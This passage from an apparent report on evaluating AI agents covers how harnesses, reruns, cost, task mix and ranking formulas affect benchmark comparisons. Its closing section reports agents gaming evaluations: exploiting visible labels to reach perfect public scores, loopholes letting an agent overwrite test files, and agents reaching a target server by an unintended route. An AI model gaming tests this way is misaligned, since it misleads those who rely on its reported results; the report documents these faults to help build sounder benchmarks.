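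The coefficient is much higher, between 0.935 and 0.994, when a client wants to rank pairings of model and harness, because the differences between harnesses are then part of what the test should measure. A profile that names both can therefore be trusted more than one that names only the model. Even with a coefficient this high, a benchmark may not be able to separate agents A and B. The values are high partly because the systems on the leaderboard range widely from weak to strong, and they would be lower for a group of close competitors.

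Hardy and colleagues also define inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how far two harnesses drawn at random would agree on the order of the models, given the same tasks:

R = (V_M + V_MT/t) / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MH + V_R/t)

A value near 1 means almost any harness would give the same order. The estimates range from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of published papers from their code. Each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, so the 95% intervals are very wide: 0.004 to 0.577 for Online Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. The intervals don't overlap, so rankings probably carry over better on CORE-Bench Hard, but we can't tell from this data how badly they carry over on Online Mind2Web.

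Even on CORE-Bench Hard, the order of the strongest models can change. In December 2025 the HAL team reported these results in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, before correcting some grading errors:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

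Opus 4.1 was the best of the four in CORE-Agent and the worst in Claude Code. With 45 tasks, its 9-point drop could be chance, but Opus 4.5's 36-point gain could not. The reliability of 0.852 was calculated across 34 models, some of which solved fewer than one task in ten, so it can be high even if the top few change places. The HAL team was unsure what caused these changes, but suggested that newer Claude models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may hold stronger models back.

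Hardy and colleagues recommend spreading tasks over more benchmarks to support claims about agents' general ability. With the same number of tasks, their projected coefficient rises from about 0.44 for one benchmark to 0.75 for nine. A firm that only wants its invoices entered would do better to test more harnesses, because it cares about one kind of task.

### Harness effects beside a rerun

Li and colleagues did not repeat unchanged runs, so they could not compare the effect of changing the harness with the variation between runs of the same setup. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, made that comparison. They ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. They also reran every model in at least one harness with nothing changed.

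Two runs with the same model and harness typically had different outcomes on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks. The figure was also 13% for two runs in different harnesses, but 26% for two runs with different models. The files that agents edited overlapped about as much between harnesses as between reruns.

Equal rates of disagreement don't rule out a harness effect, because the changed outcomes could all favour the same harness. So Liu and Han also estimated how large the effect on success rates could be, using four models and 445 other tasks. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses, the 90% interval excluded any difference above 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

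Their reruns also produced a false alarm. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of each other in the first round. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap that a team that ran only that round might have published. Over both rounds combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

Liu and Han did find some large effects. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses. OpenCode does not ask a model to continue when a reply reaches the maximum length. This ended 34 of its runs, 33 of which failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, but by less than 2 on the other 445.

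Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found small gaps. They ran two models in three harnesses, once each, on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For a given model, the harnesses' success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, but the interval for the largest gap ran from 0 to 18 points. The experiment was too small to show a moderate effect, so it is weak evidence that the harness makes no difference.

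*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) was a larger study that tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, again with one run each. Agents earned partial credit for each completed part of a task. For nine of the ten models, the best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. Much of this gap comes from one harness, Nanobot, which scored lowest for six of the nine. Without Nanobot, the gap shrinks to between 2.6 and 4.1 points for five of those six. If scores from one run through the benchmark have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified, the best and worst of seven identical configurations would differ by about 4 points by chance.

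The tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. In Goose it kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have. Other models used the command line instead.

Yao and colleagues also chose the best harness for each model on one set of tasks and tested those choices on another. Compared with using a single good harness for every model, this changed the average score by at most 0.14 points but raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points. Finding the best harness for each model seems to matter less than avoiding a bad match.

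### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about which models to compare. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice between models of similar strength. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the same harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 went from 45.9% to 55.4% when it moved to Claude Code. But models of similar strength will have similar scores, so almost any sizeable harness effect looks large beside the differences between them.

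Li and colleagues' results show how much this depends on the benchmark. The table averages each model's scores over the four shared harnesses, and each harness's scores over the five models, and gives the difference between the highest and lowest averages in each group.

| Benchmark | Range between models | Range between harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench (general terminal use) | 7.1 points | 6.4 points |
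| ALE-CLI (professional workflows) | 8.6 points | 8.2 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4 (hard command-line tasks) | 47.2 points | 6.7 points |

The harness mattered about as much as the model on two benchmarks but far less on the hardest one, where two of the models solved few tasks. When only the three strongest models are included, the ranges on Terminal-Bench 4 are 14.7 and 8.5 points. These averages also don't show which pairings do unusually well or badly, such as Claude in PI.

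Noise accounts for some of the reported effects. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points between two harnesses only about half the time, and that a test with 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference about 80% of the time. Gaps of a few points in single runs over 50 or 60 tasks are therefore uninformative.

The code that connects a harness to the benchmark, called an adapter, is also better for some harnesses than for others. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. A weaker form of this problem may affect openJiuwen, which had the highest average on all three of Li and colleagues' benchmarks. Because openJiuwen is a framework rather than a finished product, Li and colleagues assembled a coding agent from its parts. On two benchmarks, they also had the agent tell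 the model how much time was left, which they did not do for the other harnesses.

The effect of the harness probably also depends on the kind of task. In software repair, a model can read files and run tests through almost any harness. On the web, one harness may show the model a screenshot while another gives it the page's text and buttons. Kapoor and colleagues found that on Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better in Browser-Use, a browser automation tool, while OpenAI models did better in SeeAct, which relies on screenshots. That would fit the low inter-scaffold reliability on this benchmark.

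Stronger models may cope better with an unsuitable harness. In Harness-Bench, the rank correlation between a model's average score and its variation across harnesses was −0.76, where −1 would mean that a better model always varied less. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks in every run, whatever the harness. But a strong model can still be sensitive to its harness, as Claude Opus 5's score fell by 27 points between OpenHands and PI.

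The large effects that researchers have explained mostly come from specific faults, such as a missing time limit, a reply that is cut short or a missing tool. A vendor can't predict these faults from the names of the model and the harness, so it has to test the two together. Its profile has to name both, with their versions, because one small fix could remove most of an effect. The harness's settings matter too. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness into six parts: what the model observes, its context, the control loop, the available actions, stored state, and checks. Huyut's five harnesses differed in only some of these parts and could all have carried the same product name.

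### Cost, time and number of attempts

A harness or a reasoning setting can also change what each success costs. HAL, which was built to show this, publishes the cost of each result next to its accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on its 21,730 runs, which covered nine models and nine benchmarks. The table gives some entries from Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard. The last column is calculated from the other two.

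| Model and harness | Success rate | Cost of all 45 tasks | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 77.8% | $87.16 | $2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 62.2% | $68.33 | $2.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, CORE-Agent | 51.1% | $412.42 | $17.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Agent | 42.2% | $168.99 | $8.89 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, CORE-Agent | 20.0% | $12.55 | $1.39 |

Opus 4.5 succeeded nearly twice as often in Claude Code as in CORE-Agent, at about half the cost. A profile that named only the model could list the success rate and cost from either harness and still be accurate.

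HAL uses a Pareto frontier to identify the configurations worth considering. A configuration normally belongs on the frontier if no other is both cheaper and more accurate. HAL's test is stricter because it also compares each configuration with splitting the tasks between two others. Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code misses the frontier because a client could send three-quarters of the tasks to Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and the rest to DeepSeek V3.1, pay the same $68, and expect to solve 63.2%, one percentage point more. But nearly all the entries come from a single run of 45 tasks, so a one-point advantage isn't a good reason to choose one option over another.

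The cost figures also need care, because HAL's leaderboard ignores the discount that providers give for cached input, which is text a model has recently processed. Liu and Han found discounts of 71% at one vendor and 97% at another. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, openJiuwen drew 94% to 99% of its input from the cache, compared with 49% to 77% for the other harnesses. Ignoring the discount would therefore make openJiuwen look more expensive than it is. Prices also change. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after release, so a profile should give a dated price and token counts split into cached input, other input and output.

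Kapoor and colleagues use Online Mind2Web as an example of how a harness can affect cost. GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577 and scored about two points lower. Because both the model and the harness changed, this comparison can't show which one caused the ninefold difference in cost. Li and colleagues compare harnesses using the same model. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra solved 60.3% of tasks in PI at $4.66 per task, and 52.4% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94 per task.

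Liu and Han found that the cost gap between harnesses depends on the model. For some models, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but for GLM-5.3-Flash it cost three to four times as much. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. Yet mini-SWE-agent, the lightest harness, used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because it took 141 steps per task instead of 104 and each step resends the growing conversation.

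Vats and Golev report a far larger difference, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Most of this is probably an accounting error. Goose's figure works out at roughly 750 tokens per turn, which is implausibly low if each turn resends the instructions and the conversation so far. Vats and Golev took Goose's own total, while their totals for OpenCode and OpenHands explicitly include cached input. OpenCode and OpenHands differed by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8. In Harness-Bench, OpenCode used 331,000 tokens per task and Goose used 249,000.

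Higher reasoning settings don't reliably improve accuracy either. In 21 of HAL's 36 comparisons, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract describes this as reduced accuracy in most runs, which is an overstatement. The 21 include ties, and about half the comparisons would come out lower by chance if the setting made no difference. A newer leaderboard from Snorkel AI lists the reasoning setting and harness version with each result. GPT-6 Astra in Codex passed 16.3% of its 196 coding checkpoints at the highest setting listed, for $3.87 each, and 14.8% at the medium setting, for $1.33. The higher setting passed about three more checkpoints at nearly three times the price, but the two runs used different versions of Codex.

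Limits on time or on the number of requests to the model can change the success rate. In Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol in Nanobot made more than 40 requests on 85 of the 274 tasks, and completed 19 of those 85 in full. Stopping every run at 40 requests could lower the rate of full completion from 24.8% to as little as 17.9%. Vats and Golev stopped any run that reached 15 minutes, and this limit accounted for 10 of OpenCode's 28 failures with one of the models. HAL doesn't report how long tasks took, because it runs hundreds of them in parallel and delays at the model providers would distort the times. A vendor would have to measure time separately, under the load that a client would create.

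The profile should also include the number of attempts, for the same reason. The original agent B is more accurate if it enters each invoice three times and takes the majority answer, but this triples the cost.

How much a client should pay for a higher success rate depends on what a failure costs. Suppose agent B enters 90% of invoices correctly for 2 cents each, or 95% for 10 cents each with more reasoning, and each error takes $3 of a clerk's time to find and correct. Including corrections, the client pays 32 cents per invoice with the first setting and 25 cents with the second, even though the first costs less per correct entry before corrections (about 2 cents, compared with 11).

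## Comparing agents when their order depends on the task

Suppose a firm divides its invoices into routine ones and disputed ones, where it disagrees with the supplier about what it owes. New versions of agents A and B have these success rates:

| Agent | Routine | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 70% |

Which agent is better depends on the mix of invoices. If a share w of the firm's invoices is routine, agent A's overall success rate is 0.5 + 0.4w and agent B's is 0.7 + 0.1w. The rates are equal when two-thirds of invoices are routine, and agent A's is higher only above that share. If 80% are routine, agent A succeeds on 82% of invoices and agent B on 78%. If half are routine, the rates are 70% and 75%.

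The choice of agent also depends on how much errors cost. Even when 80% of invoices are routine, agent B is better if an error on a disputed invoice costs more than twice as much as one on a routine invoice.

### When one agent is simply better

Agent A would be better than agent B without qualification only if it did at least as well on every kind of task and better on at least one. No mix of tasks could then put agent B ahead. Ranking agents by this rule gives a partial order, in which some pairs, such as these two, are unranked.

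The more finely an evaluator divides the tasks, the fewer pairs of agents the rule can rank. If there are five kinds of task and two agents are equally likely to lead on each, independently of the others, one or the other will lead on all five only about 6% of the time. Real agents are often less evenly matched, but it still seems to be uncommon for one to lead on every kind of task. Milletarì and Kundu note that in Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business scenarios, no model consistently beat the others in every scenario.

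An agent can be the clear overall winner without leading on every task. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) compared eight game-playing programs on 54 Atari games. No two games produced the same ranking, yet one program, Rainbow, beat each of the others on a majority of the games.

If neither agent is better at everything, the firm may do best to use both. When 80% of invoices are routine, sending those to agent A and the disputed ones to agent B would give a success rate of 86%, compared with 82% for agent A alone. The firm has to identify disputed invoices before assigning them, and it may misdirect some. If it misdirects the same share of each type, using both agents is still better than using agent A alone as long as that share is below a third.

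### Results by task type

When agents rank differently on different tasks, the simplest way to compare them is for vendors to publish results by task type and for each buyer to weight those results by its own mix of tasks. The weighted score is only as precise as the data for the task types the buyer cares about.

Suppose each vendor tests its agent once on each of 160 routine and 40 disputed invoices and finds the rates above. For a buyer with the same 80:20 mix, agent A leads by 4 ± 7.5 points. For a buyer with equal numbers of each, agent B leads by 5 ± 11.2 points, and for one with 80% disputed invoices, by 14 ± 16.9. The interval widens because the comparison depends more on the results from the 40 disputed invoices.

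This test doesn't establish a crossover. Agent A's lead on routine invoices is 10 ± 7.7 points, but agent B's lead on disputed ones is 20 ± 21, so agent A could be at least as good on both. With 100 invoices of each type, the same leads would have margins of ±9.8 and ±13.3 points, just enough to establish both. A vendor that doesn't know its buyers' mixes should therefore oversample rare types.

Choosing the types is harder. Broad types can hide a crossover. For example, agent A might be better at routine invoices overall, but agent B better at those that run to several pages. A buyer with many such invoices would then choose the wrong agent by relying on the rate for all routine invoices. Narrower types would fix this, but each would have fewer test results.

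Changing the weights sometimes hardly affects the ranking. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks that require software tools, ranks 13 models by the average of nine measures. Giving the three measures computed by a program half the total weight instead of a third reversed the order of only one of the 78 pairs of models (Kendall's τ = 0.974 with the original ranking). Leaving out any one measure changed the ranking no more than that. An evaluator can run this sort of check in minutes, and a buyer who sees such a stable ranking doesn't need to estimate its own weights very carefully.

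### A single ability score

Item response theory, which testing agencies use for exams such as the SAT, estimates how able each test-taker is and how difficult each question is. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, an agent with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty β with this probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

In this model, an agent has an even chance of succeeding at a task when its ability, θ, equals the task's difficulty. The probability of success always rises with θ, so the agent with the higher ability has the better predicted chance on every task. The model therefore can't represent a crossover, where one agent is better on some tasks and the other is better on the rest. The common extension that gives each task its own slope can't either, because it still puts the more able agent ahead on every task.

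Fitting the Rasch model to agents A and B on equal numbers of routine and disputed invoices shows what goes wrong:

| Agent | Routine, actual | Routine, fitted | Disputed, actual | Disputed, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 83% | 50% | 57% |
| B | 80% | 87% | 70% | 63% |

Agent B gets the higher ability score because it has more successes in total, so the model wrongly predicts that it is also better at routine invoices. If 80% of the test invoices were routine, agent A would have the higher score. The ability score here depends on the mix of tasks as much as the success rate does, so it is not a property of the agent alone.

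*CWE-bench* (2026), a test of agents on computer security tasks, shows the same limitation. Every agent attempted each of 250 tasks four times, so the model's ability estimates ranked the agents in the same order as their success rates. The model also placed agents and tasks on a common scale. It predicted success rates of 77%, 61% and 42% for three tiers of agents on a task of median difficulty, and that the strongest agent would fail more often than not on 66 of the tasks.

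### Predicting results on new tasks

The Rasch model is more useful when agents have attempted different tasks, or when nobody has run the agent on the task in question. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) extends it to predict how coding agents will perform on tasks they haven't attempted. The paper treats an agent's ability as the sum of one part for its language model and one for its harness. It estimates a new task's difficulty by having language models process the task's description, the existing code, the tests and a reference solution.

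They scored the predictions by AUC, as on the flight task. AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The baseline in the table uses only average success rates. The last column shows the scores of a model fitted to all the results, including the ones it had to predict.

| What was new | Prediction | Baseline | Fitted to all results |
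|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, on four benchmarks | 0.76–0.84 | 0.66–0.73 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Pairings of a known model and a known harness, on two benchmarks | 0.92–0.93 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Whole benchmarks, two cases | 0.67–0.72 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.91 |

The high accuracy on new pairings comes mostly from knowing which tasks are hard. A baseline that used only the share of other agents that solved each task already scored about 0.85. Task difficulty doesn't help an orchestrator choose between two agents for the same task. Adding the model's and harness's contributions to ability also assumes that the same model is best in every harness, but Li and colleagues found reversals on command-line tasks.

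An orchestrator would usually have less information about a new task than Ge and colleagues had, because the task would not yet have a reference solution. With only language-model ratings of the task description, the AUC was between 0.71 and 0.79.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.937 for a model with one ability per agent and one difficulty per task. That figure was measured on results used to fit the model, so it belongs with the last column of the table. It still shows that a single dimension captures much of the pattern in agents' successes and failures, though any crossovers are in the part it does not capture.

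A single ability score can also make testing cheaper. After each result, an evaluator can update its estimate of the agent's ability and pick the task with the most uncertain outcome, where the predicted chance of success is closest to 50%. When Ge and colleagues tried this on 30 pairings of model and harness, their estimate before any testing was about as good as one based on ten random tasks. After about 40 tasks, the method of choosing them made little difference. Running all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500, so an evaluator that needs only a rough estimate of overall ability could save most of that.

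Hardy and colleagues use a statistical model that can represent crossovers. They give each AI model an overall ability plus an adjustment for each benchmark, which they don't assume carries over to other benchmarks. Agent A would have a positive adjustment for routine invoices and a negative one for disputes. This is close to publishing results by task type, except that the method pulls estimates for task types with few tests towards the agent's overall ability. It can't predict how an agent will do on a type that nobody has tested.

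### Demand scales

Another approach describes what a task requires, so that an evaluator can predict results on types of task that no agent has attempted. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and understanding other people's minds. A language model applied them to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, rating each demand from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

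Suppose a routine invoice needs level 3 in careful reading and level 1 in understanding people, and a disputed one needs levels 2 and 4. An agent with abilities of 5 and 4 would do well on routine invoices and have roughly even chances on disputed ones. An agent with abilities of 4 and 5 would do somewhat worse on routine invoices and better on disputed ones, which is the crossover between agents A and B. Zhou and colleagues found similar crossovers among 15 language models. Large models had the most knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step did better on logic and social understanding.

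Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each language model's past successes and failures to predict whether it would answer a given question correctly. The inputs were the question's 18 demand levels and a rating of how hard its answer was to guess. The average AUC was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on unseen tasks and 0.75 on unseen benchmarks. The average error in the predicted probabilities rose from about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks to 4 on unseen benchmarks. A fine-tuned language model that read the questions themselves did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on unseen ones, with an AUC of 0.79.

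These scores are not directly comparable with those of Ge and colleagues, who pooled strong and weak agents. Predicting from each agent's average success rate alone gave an AUC of up to 0.73 in their test on new tasks, but it would give only 0.5 here, because each score covers a single language model. Neither kind of AUC measures how often a method picks the better of two agents for a task, which is the measure relevant to an orchestrator.

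The ADeLe Team, which maintains these scales, argues that they have an advantage over item response theory because one model's profile doesn't depend on which other models took the test. Methods that extract abilities from a group's results miss any ability that every model in the group shares, because it explains none of the differences between them. Three such studies of language models found one, two and three underlying abilities. The team also acknowledges that its first version, from March 2025, predates much stronger models and agents. Few of the original questions required interaction with tools or other software.

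Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) cover work tasks in a later version, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*. They estimated eight abilities for six models from about 19,500 questions, and asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most for activities such as coding, checking and building rapport. A model's suitability for an activity is the average of its abilities (on a logarithmic scale), weighted by the employees' answers.

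Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first and Gemini 3 Flash second for all 18 activities. The order changed mainly among the other four models on social activities, with GPT-4o mini leading those four on building rapport, for example. The employees gave similar weights to most activities, so similar rankings were likely. The weights are also employees' opinions about which abilities matter, rather than measurements of what the activities demand. Prunty and colleagues describe the scores as comparative, so a firm can't use them to determine how often a model would succeed. The scores are also for models without a harness, and a tool for keeping track of background information could make up for a weakness in the model.

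The tests on simulated agents suggest that ability profiles published by different vendors may not be comparable. The statistical model has a baseline term, and raising every ability while lowering that term by the same amount leaves all the predictions unchanged. When each agent had its own baseline, the method recovered each agent's relative strengths well but not its overall level. It then put pairs of agents in the right order only 53% of the time, compared with 90% when all agents shared a baseline. If each vendor fitted its own profile, the profiles could describe each agent's relative strengths accurately and still give an orchestrator almost no basis for choosing between agents.

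### Pairwise contests and votes

Many public leaderboards avoid success rates altogether. Two models answer the same request, somebody picks the better answer, and a formula turns the results into ratings. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, in which an agent with rating r_A beats one with rating r_B with this probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the Rasch formula with an opponent in place of the task, and it also puts all agents on one line. Elo ratings, which come from chess, rest on the same formula. It can't represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose a third agent, C, joins the comparison, and foreign invoices count as a third type:

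| Agent | Routine | Disputed | Foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| B | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| C | 70% | 60% | 80% |

Agent A beats agent B on two of the three task types, agent B beats agent C on two, and agent C beats agent A on two. If each task type counts as one contest, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three agents the same rating and predicts that each has an even chance against either of the others.

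Adding a third agent can also reverse the order of the first two. Suppose the firm has five equally common kinds of invoice, and agent A beats agent B on three and loses on two, so agent A ranks first. The firm then adds agent C, which comes last on the three kinds where agent A leads and second on the other two. Counting each agent's wins against both rivals, agent B has seven, agent A has six and agent C has two. Agent B now ranks first, although neither it nor agent A has changed.

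This way of scoring is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same order when every pair meets equally often. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, looked for the effect in more than 100,000 votes from LMArena, where people compare chatbots' answers. Including or excluding one family of models moved others by up to four places. Removing the same number of votes at random explained some of these shifts but not all. A buyer comparing two agents should therefore look at their direct contests before their ratings.

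Having copies of an agent in the pool can also distort ratings. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, the first of three agents beats the third 90% of the time, but when the pool contains ten copies of the second agent, Elo ratings predict that the first will beat the third only 63% of the time.

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents, and then choosing a voting rule for its known properties. They consider three:

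- An agent that beats every other agent on a majority of tasks should come first.
- Adding near-copies of an agent should not change the result.
- If two separate sets of tasks have the same winner, that agent should also win on the combined set.

No rule that always names a definite winner can guarantee both the first and the third. Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, which satisfy all three by giving each agent a probability instead. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery beats it in expected head-to-head votes. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) explains that a computer can find these probabilities efficiently. With the five kinds of invoice, the method picks agent A with certainty, whether or not agent C takes part. In the cycle, it gives each agent a probability of one third. A firm that used these probabilities to assign its invoices at random would have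 a success rate of 70%, but sending each type to the agent that handles it best would give 80%.

Voting also doesn't account for the size of a lead, which is a serious drawback when success rates are available. If 60% of the firm's invoices are routine and each invoice counts as one vote, agent A wins because it is better on routine invoices. But agent B has the higher overall success rate, 76% compared with 74%, because its lead on disputes is twice as large as A's lead on routine invoices. Voting makes more sense when results have no common unit, such as speed on one task and a quality grade on another.

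The choice of ranking formula matters less when every agent is compared with every other agent on the same tasks. *DashArena* (2026), a test of how well eight AI models build data dashboards, found the same order with the Bradley–Terry model, a related statistical model and plain win rates. This was almost guaranteed, because the test had 3,325 of the 3,360 possible results, and with a complete set the Bradley–Terry model always ranks agents by their wins. The choice of tasks had more effect on the order, as leaving out one topic could move an AI model by up to two places.

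Ratings based on scattered votes can be fragile even at the top. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing a very small share of votes was enough to change the leading positions on most of the popular platforms it examined. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), a vendor that trains its model for particular tasks has to improve on more of them to reach first place by average win rate than under other rules. But an average win rate is a Borda count, so it depends on which other agents take part.

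Some methods choose the weights for the buyer. Nash averaging treats evaluation as a game in which an opponent picks the tasks hardest for the agents. On AgentBench, which has eight environments, it put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, 13.5% on household tasks and none on the other six. Under these weights, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo tied for first place, although GPT-4 came first under every voting rule that Lanctot and colleagues tried. A firm that wants an agent to enter invoices has no reason to accept weights chosen this way.

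### When to report no order

An orchestrator may request a comparison of two agents without specifying its mix of tasks. For agents A and B, the correct response is that they can't be ranked without it, but that A is better if more than two-thirds of the invoices are routine and B is better if fewer are. This is more useful than a ranking based on whatever mix the evaluator chose.

Even when the mix of tasks is known, the evidence may be too weak to rank the agents. The table shows what could be concluded from comparing agents A and B at the usual 95% confidence level, if each agent ran once on its own sample and had the success rates above.

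| Invoices tested per agent | Agent B better | No order | Agent A better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 routine, 40 disputed | Never | Up to 91% routine | Above 91% |
| 100 routine, 100 disputed | Below 36% routine | 36% to 99% | Above 99% |
| 1,000 routine, 1,000 disputed | Below 58% routine | 58% to 75% | Above 75% |

More testing narrows the middle range towards two-thirds but can't remove it. An orchestrator in that range can choose by price, or use both agents if it can tell the invoices apart.

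The top score in a long list of agents calls for extra caution because the highest of many noisy scores has usually benefited from luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examines this effect, known as the winner's curse. If ten agents all have a true success rate of 70% and each runs on a separate set of 200 tasks, the best score will be about 75% on average. Halving that five-point excess takes about four times as many tasks. An orchestrator that compares the top agent's advertised score with its own agent's score from a single test would tend to overestimate the gain from switching.

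Two profiles also can't be ranked if their scores don't share a scale, however precise the scores are. If agent A scores 82% and agent B scores 78%, we can't tell which is better when one vendor counts an invoice as disputed once the supplier complains and the other only once a lawyer gets involved. Ability scores from separately fitted models have the same problem, as do ratings from different pools of opponents. Software should check for a shared test or shared definitions before comparing two profiles' scores.

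## Whether benchmark scores measure what a profile claims

Agent B's vendor could test the agent on 10,000 invoices, compute the interval correctly and still publish the wrong success rate. The test might count wrong entries as correct, or agent B might find the answers in a file that the vendor forgot to remove.

In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write a program that classifies census records, and gave them 200 labelled examples for measuring progress. All ten runs scored 200 out of 200 (95% Wilson interval 98% to 100%). On 200 hidden examples, the programs were right only about 81% of the time, because the agents had used the visible labels as a shortcut.

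### Faulty tasks and graders

An agent should be able to complete a test task if and only if it has the skill being tested, and the grader should pass the work if and only if it is correct. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) call these conditions task validity and outcome validity in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They built a checklist from these conditions, applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks and ran experiments to measure some of the faults. Seven benchmarks had faulty tasks, seven had faulty grading, and none met every criterion for reporting. The paper's table includes CVE-Bench, a security benchmark that the researchers repaired separately.

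| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes the impossible tasks | 38% for doing nothing |
| SWE-Lancer (software jobs) | Agents can overwrite the test files | Up to 100% for solving nothing |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (web tasks) | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text, and a language model accepts empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
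| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |
| CVE-Bench | The grader counts an attack as successful if a certain command appears in a log | 32.5 points too high |

Zhu and colleagues report errors of up to 100% in relative terms, but some of these figures are possible gains rather than gains that real agents made. The KernelBench figure comes from re-examining code that an AI system had written, while the SWE-Lancer figure is what an agent could gain through a loophole. The tests are in a password-protected archive, but an agent can list and overwrite its contents without the password, so it could replace every test with one that always passes. The audit doesn't show that any ranked agent did this. The OSWorld figure also looks like an upper limit. Of the 46 tasks, 13 (28%) were broken, and the tested agent could have lost that much only if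 it would otherwise have solved all 13.

The fault in τ-bench also affects pass^k, the reliability measure that this benchmark introduced. Some of its simulated customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader checks only that the booking records are unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, ahead of the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. The do-nothing agent's pass^k stays at 38% for every k, while a real agent's falls as k rises, so a reliability test would have widened the do-nothing agent's lead. For an agent that does try, this fault could add at most 38 points, since some of its refusals would be deserved passes.

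Small grading faults matter when agents have similar scores. Several of the experiments on repeated runs and harnesses used SWE-bench Verified, whose tests miss some edge cases. According to earlier audits that Zhu and colleagues cite, agents could pass without a correct fix on 5.2% of its tasks, and 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of only 1.5 points between identical rounds on this benchmark. Grading faults could therefore shift a score by more than chance does, and rerunning the benchmark would not reveal them.

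Some checks take very little effort. A vendor can submit an empty answer to every task, then an answer that lists every possibility, and see whether either passes. Zhu and colleagues found one CVE-Bench fault because agents kept succeeding at the same attack in trial runs. The agents could reach the target server directly, and closing that route lowered their success rates by 10%.

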